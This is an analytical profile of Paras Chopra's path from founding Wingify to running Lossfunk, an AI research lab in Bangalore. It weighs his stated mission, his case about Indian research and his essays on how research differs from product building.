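# Paras Chopra and the founding of Lossfunk, a curiosity-driven AI research lab in Bangalore

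## From Wingify to an AI residency in Bangalore, 2009 to January 2025

Paras Chopra is an Indian programmer and entrepreneur who founded the software company Wingify in his early twenties and sold control of it to a private equity firm in January 2025. He now runs and funds Lossfunk, a small AI research lab in Bangalore that describes its subject as "general intelligence in all its glory". The lab grew out of Turing's Dream, a residency for programmers that Chopra opened in 2024, some months before the sale. Nearly all the evidence about his motives comes from his own blog posts and interviews, which go back to 2018. Press reports and company filings also cover the money.

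### Wingify

Wingify's main product, Visual Website Optimizer (VWO), runs A/B tests, which show different versions of a web page to different visitors and record which version gets more of them to buy or sign up. Chopra has given both early 2009 and 2010 as the company's starting date. Wingify was his fourth attempt at starting a company. In a podcast interview, Prime Venture Partners' *Paras Chopra, Chairman Wingify on inverted passion, hiring and transition* (2020), he put the earlier failures down to being an engineer who built a lot and did little to find users. So he taught himself marketing, found that he loved it, and picked a marketing product for his next try. At first he wanted only to match his salary of 50,000 rupees, about the $1,000 a month he named as his first target in Inc42's *Paras Chopra Of Wingify On Stepping Down As The CEO*.

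Chopra built the company from its own revenue, without outside investors. He puts his initial investment at roughly zero. He told NPCI, the body that runs India's retail payment systems, that this was workable because 98% of revenue came from abroad while the whole team was in India, so Wingify earned in dollars and paid its expenses in rupees. It also spent little on finding customers. Chopra was for a long time the only marketer, and he wrote so many articles about A/B testing that almost all sales began with a customer getting in touch. Venture capitalists approached him, but he says that none could explain what he would do with their money, and that he was "optimizing for day-to-day happiness" rather than for an exit. In the 2018 interview with Inc42, he compared funding to a medicine that amplifies whatever is already going on in a company, good or bad.

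By then Wingify had about $18 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR, the yearly value of its active subscriptions), and Chopra was stepping back from running it day to day. On 27 February 2018 he announced in VWO's *Wingify Is Changing The Guard. Meet The New CEO* (2018) that Sparsh Gupta would become chief executive. Chopra became chairman. Gupta had joined as chief technology officer in the company's first years and had been chief operating officer for two years.

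His explanation of this step has become blunter over time. In the 2018 announcement, he mainly wanted staff and customers to know that Gupta took the executive decisions, though he also mentioned wanting room to think, read and write. Two years later he told Prime Venture Partners that he had started companies to create new things, and that if the chief executive's job left no bandwidth for that, he should probably not hold it. In 2026 he told NPCI that scaling and operations bored him. He likes what founders call the "zero-to-one" phase, when a company is still working out what to build and whether anyone wants it, and he recalled his team making memes about the four other projects waiting behind each new one.

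Chopra's conduct before 2018 fits his later account of being bored. While VWO was growing well, he opened a separate office in Pune, deliberately away from the main product, and set himself the goal of making ten new products in 18 months. One of them, the notification service PushCrew, became Wingify's second product. His boredom therefore seems real, but it explains the 2018 handover rather than the 2025 sale, by which time Gupta had been running the company for almost seven years.

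### Nintee

With his next company, Nintee, Chopra went against nearly everything he had said about funding. Its app used AI to help people build better habits. According to Inc42's *Peak XV-Backed Nintee Shuts Operations, To Return Remaining Capital To Investors*, Chopra founded Nintee in 2022 and raised $3 million in April 2023. The investors included the venture capital firm Peak XV Partners and Kunal Shah, founder of the Indian fintech company CRED.

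The product began as a weight-loss coach and widened into a coach for habits in general. Chopra hypothesized that software could package the science of habit formation and help people through a change they wanted to make. The product attracted a small, keen group of users, who turned out to be so motivated that they would have changed anyway. Chopra had seen part of the problem by the end of the first year. In *Review of 2023* (2023), on his blog Inverted Passion, he wrote that an app can do only so much to help someone quit sugar, because most of the effort falls on that person. In the same post, he predicted an "epic" 2024 for Nintee.

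The team turned to products for learning but found that a new consumer app has to compete with YouTube, Instagram and Fortnite for attention. Nintee closed in April 2024. Chopra said at the time that he could not convince himself the idea would ever make a business large enough for venture capital, and that most of the money remained unspent. In his year-end review on Inverted Passion, he wrote that about 75% had been returned to investors, which would be some $2.25 million if the April 2023 round was all that Nintee had raised. Inc42 reported in April that severance pay was four months' salary, but Chopra wrote in December that everyone had received six months' salary. The staff of about ten also had an open offer of jobs at Wingify.

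Chopra called Nintee "a crash course on human behavior and psychology" in the closing announcement. His December review names three mistakes. The first was trying to change people's habits at all, when he already knew that what people do often differs from what they say they want. The second was taking venture capital before "product-market fit", the point at which a product has demonstrable demand. Once he had investors, he had a target valuation to reach by the next round, which put him under time pressure when the work could not yet deliver growth to a schedule. He could have paid for the early stage himself, but took outside funding because he wanted to be accountable to somebody. The third mistake was hiring a full team too soon, after which he spent his time keeping ten people motivated and occupied.

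The first of these is about habit apps. The other two are about doing exploratory work with other people's money and a payroll, and would also apply to a research project. Chopra's next project, Turing's Dream, had no venture investors and did not pay its participants. This clear difference from Nintee suggests, but does not prove, that he designed it with Nintee in mind.

### Turing's Dream

After closing Nintee, Chopra went back to studying. He read AI papers, wrote code, ran small experiments on scaling laws (how a model's performance changes with its size and training data), and tried to make language models more creative. He wrote on Inverted Passion that this made him "very, very happy".

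Chopra was also returning to an earlier interest. As an undergraduate he had done research in computational biology and machine learning and had published papers. According to his review, Inverted Passion (2025), he started Wingify soon after graduation and it left no room for science. He told NPCI that research was his childhood dream. He made both remarks after starting a lab, which may have coloured his memory, but there is earlier evidence of the interest. His biography on the VWO site mentions a background in machine learning, and in 2020, as chairman, he listed machine learning first among the areas of the business he still worked on himself.

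Chopra had considered a similar idea in 2018, when he told Inc42 that he was thinking about grants for people who wanted to leave their jobs and write open-source software. He reasoned that skilled people could create a lot of value by working without expecting a return. In 2024 he took a space near his home in Indiranagar, a neighbourhood of Bangalore, and began inviting people to an unpaid six-week residency there to work on AI projects of their own choice. He said his motive was a "selfish desire to be around smart people".

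Turing's Dream listed its terms on a web page titled *Six-week Residency for Programmers to Explore AI deeply*. Residents could attend in person, online or both, with about ten seats available in person. They had to put in at least 15 hours a week. The residency offered no stipend, housing or food, and residents were advised to think of it as an unpaid sabbatical. It had daily check-ins and a weekly huddle but no mentors. Residents could work on almost any project, such as training a model from scratch, building a benchmark, following up an obscure idea or hacking something for fun. Chopra encouraged them to publish their code, and anyone who finished became a permanent member of the community. He expected the first batch to start in September 2024, with rolling admissions after that.

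Applicants needed at least an intermediate grasp of some area of AI. The page ended with a line of code that prints "Turing's Dream needs you", written in Brainfuck, a joke programming language with eight symbols.

The page for Turing's Dream also listed people who should stay away. One group was those building "wrappers", thin products that pass their users' requests to somebody else's foundation model and add little of their own. A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains at great cost on broad data and that many products can use. The other group was people who wanted a tangible result, such as a co-founder. According to the page, Turing's Dream was NOT a startup accelerator. The right applicant would work on AI even without pay.

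These exclusions ruled out the people one would expect a successful software founder to attract, especially in Bangalore. Without money or mentors, the residency had only a desk and good company to offer, which suits someone who wants to explore a subject for its own sake and hardly anyone else. In 2024, Chopra's objection to building on other people's models was about motive. He has since added an economic argument, telling NPCI that such applications will become a commodity because the companies that own the foundation models can rebuild them. Working unpaid is an imperfect test of curiosity because it also favors people with savings, although 15 hours a week leaves room for a part-time job and perhaps a full-time one.

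The residency started on time. By 25 September 2024, *Atharva's Summary*, a set of meetup notes, mentioned a participant from Turing's Dream showing an open-source library for generating synthetic data sets. By the end of the year, two batches had finished, and visitors were giving talks that Chopra recorded and put on YouTube. The filter worked less well than he had hoped. Would-be founders still came, which was one of his reasons for turning Turing's Dream into Lossfunk in 2025.

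### The sale to Everstone

Wingify, meanwhile, had kept growing under Gupta. Sources give different revenue figures, largely because they refer to different dates and measure different things. Chopra's own annual reviews put annual recurring revenue at almost $40 million at the end of 2023 and $48 million at the end of 2024. The filed accounts give revenue over a financial year, in rupees. It was 288.61 crore (a crore is ten million) in the year to March 2024, according to Shaikh (2025) in *Bootstrapping Success*, and 386 crore in the year to March 2025, according to Entrackr (2025). Press coverage after the sale still included an outdated figure of "more than $30 Mn".

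On 24 January 2025 the Singapore-based private equity firm Everstone Capital (2025) announced that it had acquired a majority stake in Wingify. According to its press release, which did not include the price, Wingify had annual recurring revenue of over $50 million. Gupta stayed on as chief executive, and he and the leadership team kept most of their shares. Chopra remained a shareholder and board member, with no part in daily operations.

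The widely quoted price is $200 million, but reports differ on what it covers. Inc42's *Everstone Acquires Bootstrapped SaaS Major Wingify For $200 Mn* reported it as the sum paid for the majority stake. Shaikh, writing in the business newspaper Mint, reported that Everstone was buying 80%, that the payment details were not public, and that the deal valued all of Wingify at about $200 million. On that reading, the stake cost about $160 million, shared among everyone who sold. A day later, Mint's *Wingify's Chopra eyes tech subsidy for new AI venture* (Ghosh, 2025) credited Chopra personally with $200 million, which Shaikh's more careful account rules out. Chopra clearly became rich enough to fund a small lab, but his exact wealth is not on record.

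Chopra was still among Wingify's three largest shareholders in March 2026, according to Inc42 (2026), although he wrote in his 2025 review that he had "exited" his stake. At that time Everstone held 74% and the founders together held 8.5%.

Chopra, who had stopped running Wingify in 2018, told NPCI that as his interest faded he did not want merely to be associated with the company, and that selling it gave him "the time and means" to go back to research. He seems to have had the time already, as he had been reading papers since the spring of 2024 and hosting residents since the autumn, before Everstone's money arrived. The sale gave him the means to work on a larger scale. By 6 February he was looking for government-subsidised computing power and planning to put his proceeds into a lab that would build reasoning models.

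## The change from residency to research lab, and its stated mission

Chopra's first public plan after selling Wingify was to set up a lab in India to build reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. He announced the plan on X and LinkedIn. According to Inc42's *Paras Chopra Plans Reasoning Model AI Lab After Leaving Wingfy*, the lab would focus on efficiency because it would not have the billion-dollar chip budgets of Western labs. His planned methods included distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and pruning, which removes the parts of a network that contribute least. He hoped that "superintelligent reasoning models that think creatively" would help solve poverty, cancer and the mysteries of the universe and consciousness.

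Chopra was also gathering a team to write a proposal for the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that subsidises computing power and pays for Indian models. The venture had no public name when Vardhan reported the plan in *Paras Chopra to launch advanced AI lab in India*. By 6 February 2025, Ghosh was calling it Lossfunk and describing its goal as building a foundation model. Chopra told Ghosh that building one "has to be government supported, because it's really about capacity building".

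The government's call for proposals, IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*, asked for state-of-the-art models trained on Indian data and drew more than 500 proposals. In December 2025 PIB, the government's press office, named twelve winners, and Lossfunk was not among them. One winner, the analytics company Fractal, received 34.58 crore rupees for what Entrepreneur called India's first large reasoning model. The mission therefore funded a model of the kind Chopra had described, but Fractal is building it. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* later put the number of approved proposals at 20, so the December list was not final. It is unclear whether Chopra ever submitted his proposal.

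### Turing's Dream becomes Lossfunk

Chopra also gave the name Lossfunk to his residency, Turing's Dream. In his year-end review, Inverted Passion (2025), he wrote that he had renamed it and turned it towards research because he wanted "intellectual stimulation" more than the company of would-be founders. After the sale he was tempted to "retire" into investing and mentoring, and he thought Turing's Dream would have been a perfect starting point. But he no longer enjoyed talking about product-market fit, while discussions of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and scaling laws excited him.

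Chopra (2025) posted on 4 November that Lossfunk had been pursuing the research for "roughly 6 months", so it seems to have begun in about May 2025, about three months after the name first appeared in Mint. The six-week residency continued under the new name, and Lossfunk now requires residents to be in the Bangalore office at least a few days a week. People with products to sell also kept coming. *Public schedule for the invite*, an undated programme of talks, includes one on taking a dictation app "from 0 to 3K revenue" during the speaker's time there.

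By November 2025 the lab had ruled out what Chopra had proposed in February. Lossfunk's charter describes a lab for independent researchers that builds neither foundation models nor products and is "more like the Santa Fe Institute than OpenAI". The Santa Fe Institute, a private non-profit research centre founded in New Mexico in 1984, studies complex systems such as economies, ant colonies and brains, whose many simple parts interact to produce behaviour that none has alone. It has no departments, and physicists there work alongside biologists and economists.

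The comparison with the Santa Fe Institute fits Lossfunk's independence and mix of subjects, but it fits the people less well. The institute was founded by senior scientists, several of them from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Lossfunk takes undergraduates and recent graduates, typically for six to 24 months, and calls itself a launching pad for their careers.

In his review, Chopra explains why he turned away from startups but doesn't mention the reasoning-model plan, and his reasons for dropping it are not known. In June 2026, The Ken's podcast *Zero Shot* presented Lossfunk as the result of his decision that his next project would have no product and barely any commercial purpose. That may describe where he ended up, but it omits the weeks when he was recruiting engineers to build a model for use around the world. Some of the early interests survived. Consciousness and the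 universe, which in February 2025 were mysteries for a future model to solve, were on the lab's own list of research questions a year later.

### A "third place" for research

In a 2026 interview for NPCI's *Innovators Playground*, Chopra called for "a third place beyond academia and the industry", where people could ask bold questions. He said academics must publish or perish, so they choose questions that will reliably yield a paper and take small steps. He gave the example of a student who wants to study how consciousness relates to language, and said an advisor would refuse because the question is too ambiguous to make progress on. At Lossfunk, a project is supposed to start from a question that somebody is deeply curious about, and publishing a paper is secondary. Chopra had already warned his recruits about this in a July 2025 essay, Lossfunk's *Manifesto for doing good science in AI*,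 which lists aiming for papers instead of discoveries among the common pitfalls of AI research.

Academics in India make similar complaints. In a 2026 blog post, *Why doesn't India produce the cutting-edge science its scientists are capable of*, one of them objects that institutions judge productivity as if all research took the same time to set up. A lab that analyses existing data can publish almost at once, while one that must first build an experimental facility may need years. The post's example of quick research is applying machine learning to datasets, so the pressure to publish falls hardest on experimentalists, and an AI lab does little to help them.

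Universities have also housed some unfashionable work. Outlook Business' *India's deep tech future begins with basic science* points out that AI grew out of curiosity about memory and learning, and that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks through long periods when funding and interest had dried up. They shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and both spent most of their careers as university professors. Philosophers and neuroscientists at universities have also studied consciousness for decades. Chopra's example is more convincing if the student is a doctoral candidate in computer science who needs a thesis in a few years.

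A better argument for a third place is access. The journal article *Third spaces for science* (2026) argues that independent researchers often lack the institutional conditions for work that is sustainable and credible to the public. It proposes third spaces as "essential complements to academia and industry", a more modest role than the "alternative" in Chopra's manifesto. An undergraduate with an odd question and no supervisor gets something from Lossfunk that would be hard to find elsewhere in Bangalore.

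Chopra also calls the work at industrial labs incremental, saying that people who join the companies behind today's foundation models are "making tweaks" to what is already there. This is the weakest part of his case, because industrial labs have produced major advances, including one he praised earlier in the same interview. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design used in nearly all current language models, came mostly from researchers at Google. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Years of tweaks to language models have also added up to very large gains.

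Chopra can fairly claim that a company with a product to improve will not pay many people to look for its replacement. Lossfunk has no such product, and in his review he also celebrated having no investors, committees or gatekeepers. But only Chopra is free of gatekeepers, since everyone else has to propose a project that fits one of his themes.

### The case about India

Chopra's other motive is national. He told NPCI that he wants to find out why India, with more people than the United States or China, is so far behind both in research. "How many Nobel prizes have we won after Independence? I think zero", he said. In fact, Mother Teresa and Kailash Satyarthi have won the peace prize since 1947, and Amartya Sen the economics prize, all as Indian citizens. But he is right about the sciences. C. V. Raman won the physics prize in 1930, and the Indian-born scientists who have won since, such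 as Venkatraman Ramakrishnan in 2009, were citizens of other countries.

His wider claim also needs adjusting. Confluence's *Some Measures to Boost Research in India* ranks India third in the world for total research output, behind China and the United States, and says the country needs to shift from volume to quality. India's output per person is still low, since it has the world's largest population. But Chopra infers how much research India ought to produce from its number of talented people, without accounting for funding. India spends about 0.7% of its GDP on research and development, while the United States and China each spend several times that share.

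Others agree with parts of his diagnosis. Vivek Polshettiwar, a professor at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, blames a culture of "Chalta Hai" (roughly, "it'll do"). He wants institutions to "reward courage over conformity", but also wants research spending to rise to 3% of GDP. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that Indian AI policy had concentrated on computing hardware and, to some extent, models for Indian languages, while neglecting data, talent and research.

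Chopra puts much of the blame on emigration and pay. He told NPCI that the best graduates leave for the United States, and that India should remove the salary caps on its professors so that universities can compete with OpenAI, Meta and Google. Lossfunk does little to solve either problem. According to its charter, the lab will not compete with commercial labs on pay, and it celebrates when people move on to industry or graduate school, which for some will presumably mean going to the United States. The lab can offer them a first taste of research before they choose, and Chopra hopes that many more such labs will appear.

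Finally, Chopra argues that India cannot win by copying. He told NPCI that India had several tens of thousands of "H100 equivalent" chips (the H100 is an Nvidia processor used as a common unit of AI computing power), against millions in the United States. In a June 2026 post about "sovereign" models, which a country builds for itself, Chopra (2026) put the Indian figure at 50,000 to 100,000. He wrote that India needs such models, but that matching Fable, Anthropic's leading model, is "a compute and funding game".

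These numbers look about right. An Indian minister quoted in Digital Watch's *Driving Indias AI Future Growth Innovation and Impact* said the country's shared public facility had 38,000 chips, with a target of 100,000. That figure includes chips of every type but excludes privately owned ones. In the US, Meta said in early 2024 that it would have the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, so "millions" is a safe estimate for the whole country.

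Chopra concludes that India should look for a fundamentally different approach. His favourite example is the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts while language models need "cities worth of electricity". The comparison is a little unfair, because 20 watts powers one person's brain and a data centre serves millions of users. But brains also learn from far less data than language models, and nobody fully understands how.

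A bigger gap in the argument is that Lossfunk publishes its papers and often its code. If a researcher in Bangalore did find a much more efficient way to build AI, American companies could read about the method at once and run it on their millions of chips. Something like this happened with the transformer, which Google invented and OpenAI turned into ChatGPT. A discovery would bring India credit and perhaps a head start, but keeping the lead would again take computing power and money.

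India also has options between copying the leaders and starting from scratch. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras, sees an opportunity for Indian companies to build models for particular industries and Indian languages. Chopra does not reject such work. He agreed with his interviewer that India needs both to keep adopting current models and to do foundational research, but said he saw little of the latter.

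### The lab's questions

In March 2026 Lossfunk's home page listed twelve areas of interest, and only about half concerned AI. One was whether there is a mathematical multiverse, and whether the anthropic principle (reasoning from the fact that observers like us exist) could prove it. Another was what an ant colony can teach us about consciousness. Others were closer to ordinary AI research, such as how to model novelty mathematically, or how to solve continual learning, the problem of getting a model to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

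The entry on AI safety included the question "is orthogonality thesis false?" In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky states the thesis as the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on this claim, because if it is true, making a system smarter will not by itself make it kind. Another question in the entry was what homeostasis could teach us about safety. A body keeps its temperature near a set point and does not seek ever more heat. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* applies the same idea to AI, with targets that a system can overshoot as well as fall short of, so that it has less reason to pursue any of them to extremes.

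None of the papers on the March page addresses the orthogonality question, so it is better read as a doubt than as a position. The manifesto had not discussed safety. When Chopra posted it on the forum LessWrong, a reader searched it for "safe", "beneficial" and "align", found nothing relevant, and asked how he would ensure that the lab's impact was positive.

By June 2026, Lossfunk had removed the question from its home page and narrowed its focus to three directions: AI that adapts to a new domain, creativity in artificial systems, and the biological foundations of intelligence. The new page defines intelligent systems as those that achieve their goals even in situations they have not encountered before. This definition allows any goal, so it is consistent with the thesis that the lab had been doubting.

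The narrower list is also closer to what Chopra says he thinks about most. He told NPCI that he is obsessed with how brains produce intelligence, in birds and dolphins as well as people. He also wonders why technology has advanced so much in the last thousand years, when human brains have hardly changed in a hundred thousand. He suggested that intelligence may lie less in a single brain or model than in the tools and culture around it. In practice, the lab's range is still wide. At a research showcase in 2026, Lossfunk scheduled one talk on whether AI could become a new human sense and another on whether an AI agent still behaves the same way after its memory is compressed.

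### What would count as success

NPCI asked Chopra what he would call success in three to five years. He first named papers at leading machine-learning conferences such as ICML and ICLR, then, a step further, startups based on research. A "really ambitious" result would be the next OpenAI, DeepMind or DeepSeek coming out of India. Beyond that, he hoped for more Nobel prizes in ten to 20 years.

This is an odd list for a man who had just written in his review that he had "zero drive to impress anyone" or to enter any competition. It includes conference papers, which he blames universities for chasing. Startups come second, though he had turned Turing's Dream away from would-be founders. The list also mentions OpenAI, the charter's example of what Lossfunk is not.

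Chopra would probably answer that all of these are by-products. He described them to NPCI as "downstream of great research", and he wrote in Lossfunk's manifesto that greatness "cannot be planned, it can only be stumbled upon". The later items are also hopes for India more than targets for one small lab, and Lossfunk's charter calls spin-off companies rare and "not the goal of the lab". This defence is weaker for papers, because the same charter says that "our goal as a lab" is to publish in major journals and at the main conferences. A researcher who reads that will reasonably choose questions that reviewers are likely to accept.

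Curiosity is a much easier standard to meet than winning Nobel prizes. Chopra had opened the residency to be around smart people, and he told NPCI that at Lossfunk he already is. By that measure, the lab succeeded as soon as the right people arrived, whereas nobody could judge it by Nobel prizes before the late 2030s.

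## How Chopra separates research from product work

Chopra had spent about 15 years building products, and the first people he gathered at Turing's Dream were programmers. Lossfunk's manifesto, which he published for incoming researchers on 7 July 2025, is subtitled "aka why building things != doing research" (!= means "is not equal to" in many programming languages). Three more essays followed in the lab's newsletter: *What is research and how to do it?*, *How to choose research problems* and *What's the point of doing research?* On Inverted Passion, Chopra described the series as an attempt to build "a mental model" of scientific research.

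In the manifesto, which he calls a personal opinion, Chopra defines good science as discovering knowledge that is both novel and impactful. Knowledge is novel if nobody has explored it before, and impactful if, once communicated, it guides a community's efforts for years. Chopra considers impact the more important of the two, although nobody can confirm it until those years have passed. His definition counts any influence, good or bad, so the LessWrong reader's question about positive impact was fair.

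### Engineers and scientists

Chopra describes an engineer's job as delivering something that works in the real world by whatever means possible, including handling edge cases, designing an interface and combining systems. A scientist, in his description, makes a precise claim about a phenomenon and provides evidence for it. Chopra thinks engineers who turn to research easily mistake a working system for a scientific result. He tells them to find the part of the system about which they can claim something new and important, isolate it, and run experiments on it, including ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes.

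A/B testing, Chopra's old business, shows that a controlled experiment is not necessarily science on this definition. An A/B test can support a precise claim that nobody knew to be true beforehand, such as that a green button gets 5% more sign-ups than a blue one. But the result matters only to one company, and only while it keeps that web page, so the test fails on impact.

Chopra has approached jokes written by language models as both product work and research. Lossfunk once had a take-home assignment to build a pipeline of language models that could produce good jokes, which is an engineering task. In *How funny are the frontier AI models?*, a 2026 post on his blog, he asked whether newer models write funnier original jokes than older ones, a question that can be answered even if none of the jokes is usable.

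### The seven steps

The manifesto ends with seven steps. Earlier, Chopra uses a toaster as an example of a working product that could still lead to some science if somebody studied what makes toasting even or how different heating materials interact with the bread. He takes the example no further, so the moisture hypothesis and experiments below are invented to show how the steps fit together.

1. Choose a domain you are curious about. Here it is what makes bread toast evenly.
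2. Read everything until you find no new insights. Chopra takes notes on what each paper missed and keeps a spreadsheet of possible experiments. The toaster researcher would read about browning, radiant heat and the structure of bread.
3. Think about what everyone is missing. Suppose that all earlier studies adjusted the heating wires and treated the bread as uniform.
4. Hypothesize, by putting forward a precise claim. "Toasters heat unevenly" is too vague. "Differences in moisture across a slice cause more uneven browning than the gaps between the wires" is precise enough to be wrong.
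5. Experiment. In one toaster, compare ordinary slices with slices dried to the same moisture throughout, and measure how much the colour varies. Then hold the moisture constant and change the gaps.
6. Validate the claim by gathering evidence in other contexts, such as rye bread, thicker slices and other toasters.
7. Communicate the result by writing a paper.

The research has not improved the toaster. An engineer might have solved the problem in an afternoon by turning the slice around halfway through, without learning the cause. The researcher knows the cause but still has to answer Chopra's last question about the toaster, whether the discovery is "impactful or merely novel". It is probably just novel if moisture matters only in toasters, but food scientists might use the result for years if it also explains uneven browning in industrial ovens.

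The paper comes last because Chopra considers aiming for papers a trap. He points out that many papers are never read or cited, and writes that one too trivial to change anyone's opinion contributes nothing. He still wants researchers to keep the eventual paper in the back of their minds, because writing one forces them to make precise claims backed by evidence. In 2026 he gave a similar reason for not letting AI write a first draft: "When you delegate writing, you delegate thinking".

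### How much evidence a claim needs

Chopra holds that researchers need evidence in proportion to the scope of their claims. If they claim that something is widely true, they have to show it in a variety of contexts or narrow the claim. For example, tests on one loaf in one toaster support a claim only about that loaf and toaster.

Chopra's model is Charles Darwin, who he says waited 20 years to publish because he wanted to be sure that natural selection applied to all species and not only to finches. But Darwin published the theory in 1858, after Alfred Russel Wallace had sent him much the same one, and *On the Origin of Species* followed a year later. By waiting for more evidence, Darwin nearly lost the novelty that Chopra also requires. In AI, where many groups work on the same problems, a rival with the same idea may appear within weeks.

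Chopra added another rule after Aditya D Silva pointed out that it was missing. It says that researchers should treat a good result as a probable mistake until they have ruled out the alternatives. He reasons that discoveries both new and important are rare, so any given result is unlikely to be one. Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in 100 is right, and that an experiment always confirms a right idea but also confirms 5% of the wrong ones. Testing 100 ideas would confirm the right one and about five wrong ones, so a positive result would have only about a one in six chance of being real.

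The mistakes he has in mind are bugs in the code, a lucky random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices) and unintentional p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one looks significant. He advises that before making big claims, researchers ask friends or colleagues to argue against the result.

Chopra's own joke study mostly follows these rules. He had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic write jokes around pairs of random words, and 62 people rated the jokes without knowing which model had written them. He reported excluding 183 people who gave up partway. They had rated only 3.7% of jokes as worth a laugh, compared with 10.6% among the online raters who finished, so he warned that his results probably made the models look funnier than they are. He also pointed out the wide error bars.

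But he concluded that models are "clearly" getting better at jokes over time, because their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.714 with their release dates. With only six models, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The only two small models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, were also among the three weakest, so size may explain part of the trend. The evidence supports the narrower claim that three of these six models were funnier than the other three.

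Chopra opens another blog post by saying that he may have found two Earth-sized planets that morning. He had searched data from TESS, a NASA space telescope, for stars that dim slightly at regular intervals. He calls the planets "candidates", but one of the stars dims by only 0.02%. Instrument noise or another star in the same patch of sky could also cause that, and one morning is little time to rule those out. He may hold blog posts to a lower standard than papers.

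### Research as reducing uncertainty

The second essay grew out of a talk that Shashwat Goel, an AI researcher, gave at Lossfunk about how he does research. Chopra wrote that he had started from what Goel said, then "modified and extended it". He mostly doesn't say which ideas are Goel's and which are his own. One of the lab's core projects is to speed up AI research with AI, and for that he wanted to describe research as an algorithm. He added that he was describing only one way of working, and that he agreed with *Against Method*, in which the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argues that science has no single method.

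Chopra now defines research as reducing uncertainty in humanity's knowledge about the world. He separates personal uncertainties, where somebody already knows the answer, from those of a whole community, where nobody does. Resolving the personal kind is just learning. Kanjun (2021) had made much the same distinction in *Research as Understanding*, writing that research starts when our questions reach a point where nobody has the answer. Chopra says most uncertainties turn out to be personal, so a researcher should begin by surveying the literature.

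Chopra thinks the answer research produces has to be new to everyone, but the method can be old. His example is applying existing ways of benchmarking models to a field where nobody has used them. A researcher can also contribute by pointing out a problem the community has overlooked.

The essay adds a procedure for the early steps, which the manifesto had described in little detail. The researcher draws a tree that starts from a broad question and branches into narrower ones, and at each branch writes down the main assumptions, key results and unresolved points. They then rank these unresolved points by impact, neglectedness (whether others will soon settle them anyway) and tractability (whether the researcher can make progress with available resources), and choose one for the next six to nine months. Chopra advises becoming attached to a problem but staying open about the solution, because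 ideas come and go.

Chopra advises researchers to start with the experiments that will teach them the most, which he calls "minimal viable experiments", even though the easiest ones are tempting. The project should stop once the evidence supports one key message, and the researcher then has to market the paper.

Chopra separates research from product work by what each produces, but he has brought many of his working habits from startups. Founders are advised to build a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that can show whether anyone wants it, and to care more about the customer's problem than about their own solution.

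### Choosing for impact when greatness "cannot be planned"

The manifesto's remark that greatness cannot be planned echoes the title of a 2015 book by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that the steps towards a great discovery rarely look like the discovery, so an ambitious goal is a poor guide to the next step. In one of their experiments, simulated robots had to escape a maze full of dead ends. Selecting robots that did something new nearly always produced one that got out, while selecting those that ended up closer to the exit rarely did. Their argument, if right, is a reason to be wary of the advice in Chopra's second essay to rank research questions by expected impact.

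The two pieces of advice conflict less if they apply at different stages. In the manifesto, researchers choose a domain out of curiosity and later rank the questions inside it, looking only several months ahead. In *On what to work on*, Trott defends a similar combination. He calls it a kind of hubris to plan more than one move ahead, but says that researchers can still compare possible papers by their impact, tractability and neglectedness.

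The harder problem comes from Chopra's own scale of uncertainties, which he says he came up with himself. It has four levels:

- known uncertainties, which a community has identified but cannot yet answer
- foundational assumptions, where the field may be asking the wrong questions
- conceptual blind spots, which nobody can express within the field's current framework
- domain boundaries, which concern what counts as part of the field at all

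Chopra thinks impact rises and feasibility falls with each level, and he recommends working at the highest level where one can make concrete progress. But a researcher cannot add a blind spot to a tree of questions if nobody in the field can yet express it. The tree therefore works best for known uncertainties, which Chopra expects to matter least, and he still has to rely on curiosity and luck at the higher levels.

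Goel does not seem to have settled the matter either. He asked on X how researchers choose between several promising ideas and got 48 comments but, as he writes in *The Research Process*, "obviously no single answer". The most liked reply was to roll a 25-sided die, and one of his favourites was to rank ideas by criteria including expected impact, novelty, feasibility and personal obsession.

Chopra may also care less about impact than the manifesto suggests. According to The Ken's *Lossfunk is the third space for Indian AI, beyond industry and academia*, he accepts that some of the lab's questions will lead only to a paper or two, because building a "research attitude" may be the whole point. On that view, a project that influences nobody is still worthwhile if it teaches someone to do research. That is a reasonable aim for a lab full of beginners, but it differs from trying to change a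 field for years.

### Methods that work before anyone can explain them

Engineering and science are hard to separate in machine learning, because its methods often work long before anyone knows why. In 2015 two Google researchers introduced batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a neural network during training and makes the network learn much faster. They thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer from shifting as the earlier layers changed. In 2018, when the method was already very widely used, researchers at MIT deliberately put such shifts back in and found that the networks still trained about as well.

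Chopra's distinction covers this case. He asks for a precise claim backed by evidence. "Networks with this layer learn faster" is such a claim, and the original experiments supported it. The explanation was a separate claim with much weaker support. The manifesto would exclude only a team that built a faster network and never found out which part made it fast.

His distinction works less well for record scores. Many AI papers report a new "state of the art" (SOTA), the best result so far on some benchmark. Chopra calls pursuing SOTA an engineering project and says it may not be a good idea, because somebody will soon do better and the method may not work elsewhere. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest and got an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Although others beat their score within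 a year, their network changed the direction of the field, so it meets Chopra's test of impact about as well as anything in the history of AI.

He could reply that the score mattered as evidence for the broader claim that large neural networks trained on a lot of data would beat hand-designed features. That seems right, but it means a contest entry can also be a good experiment, so whether chasing a record is science depends on what the record would show.

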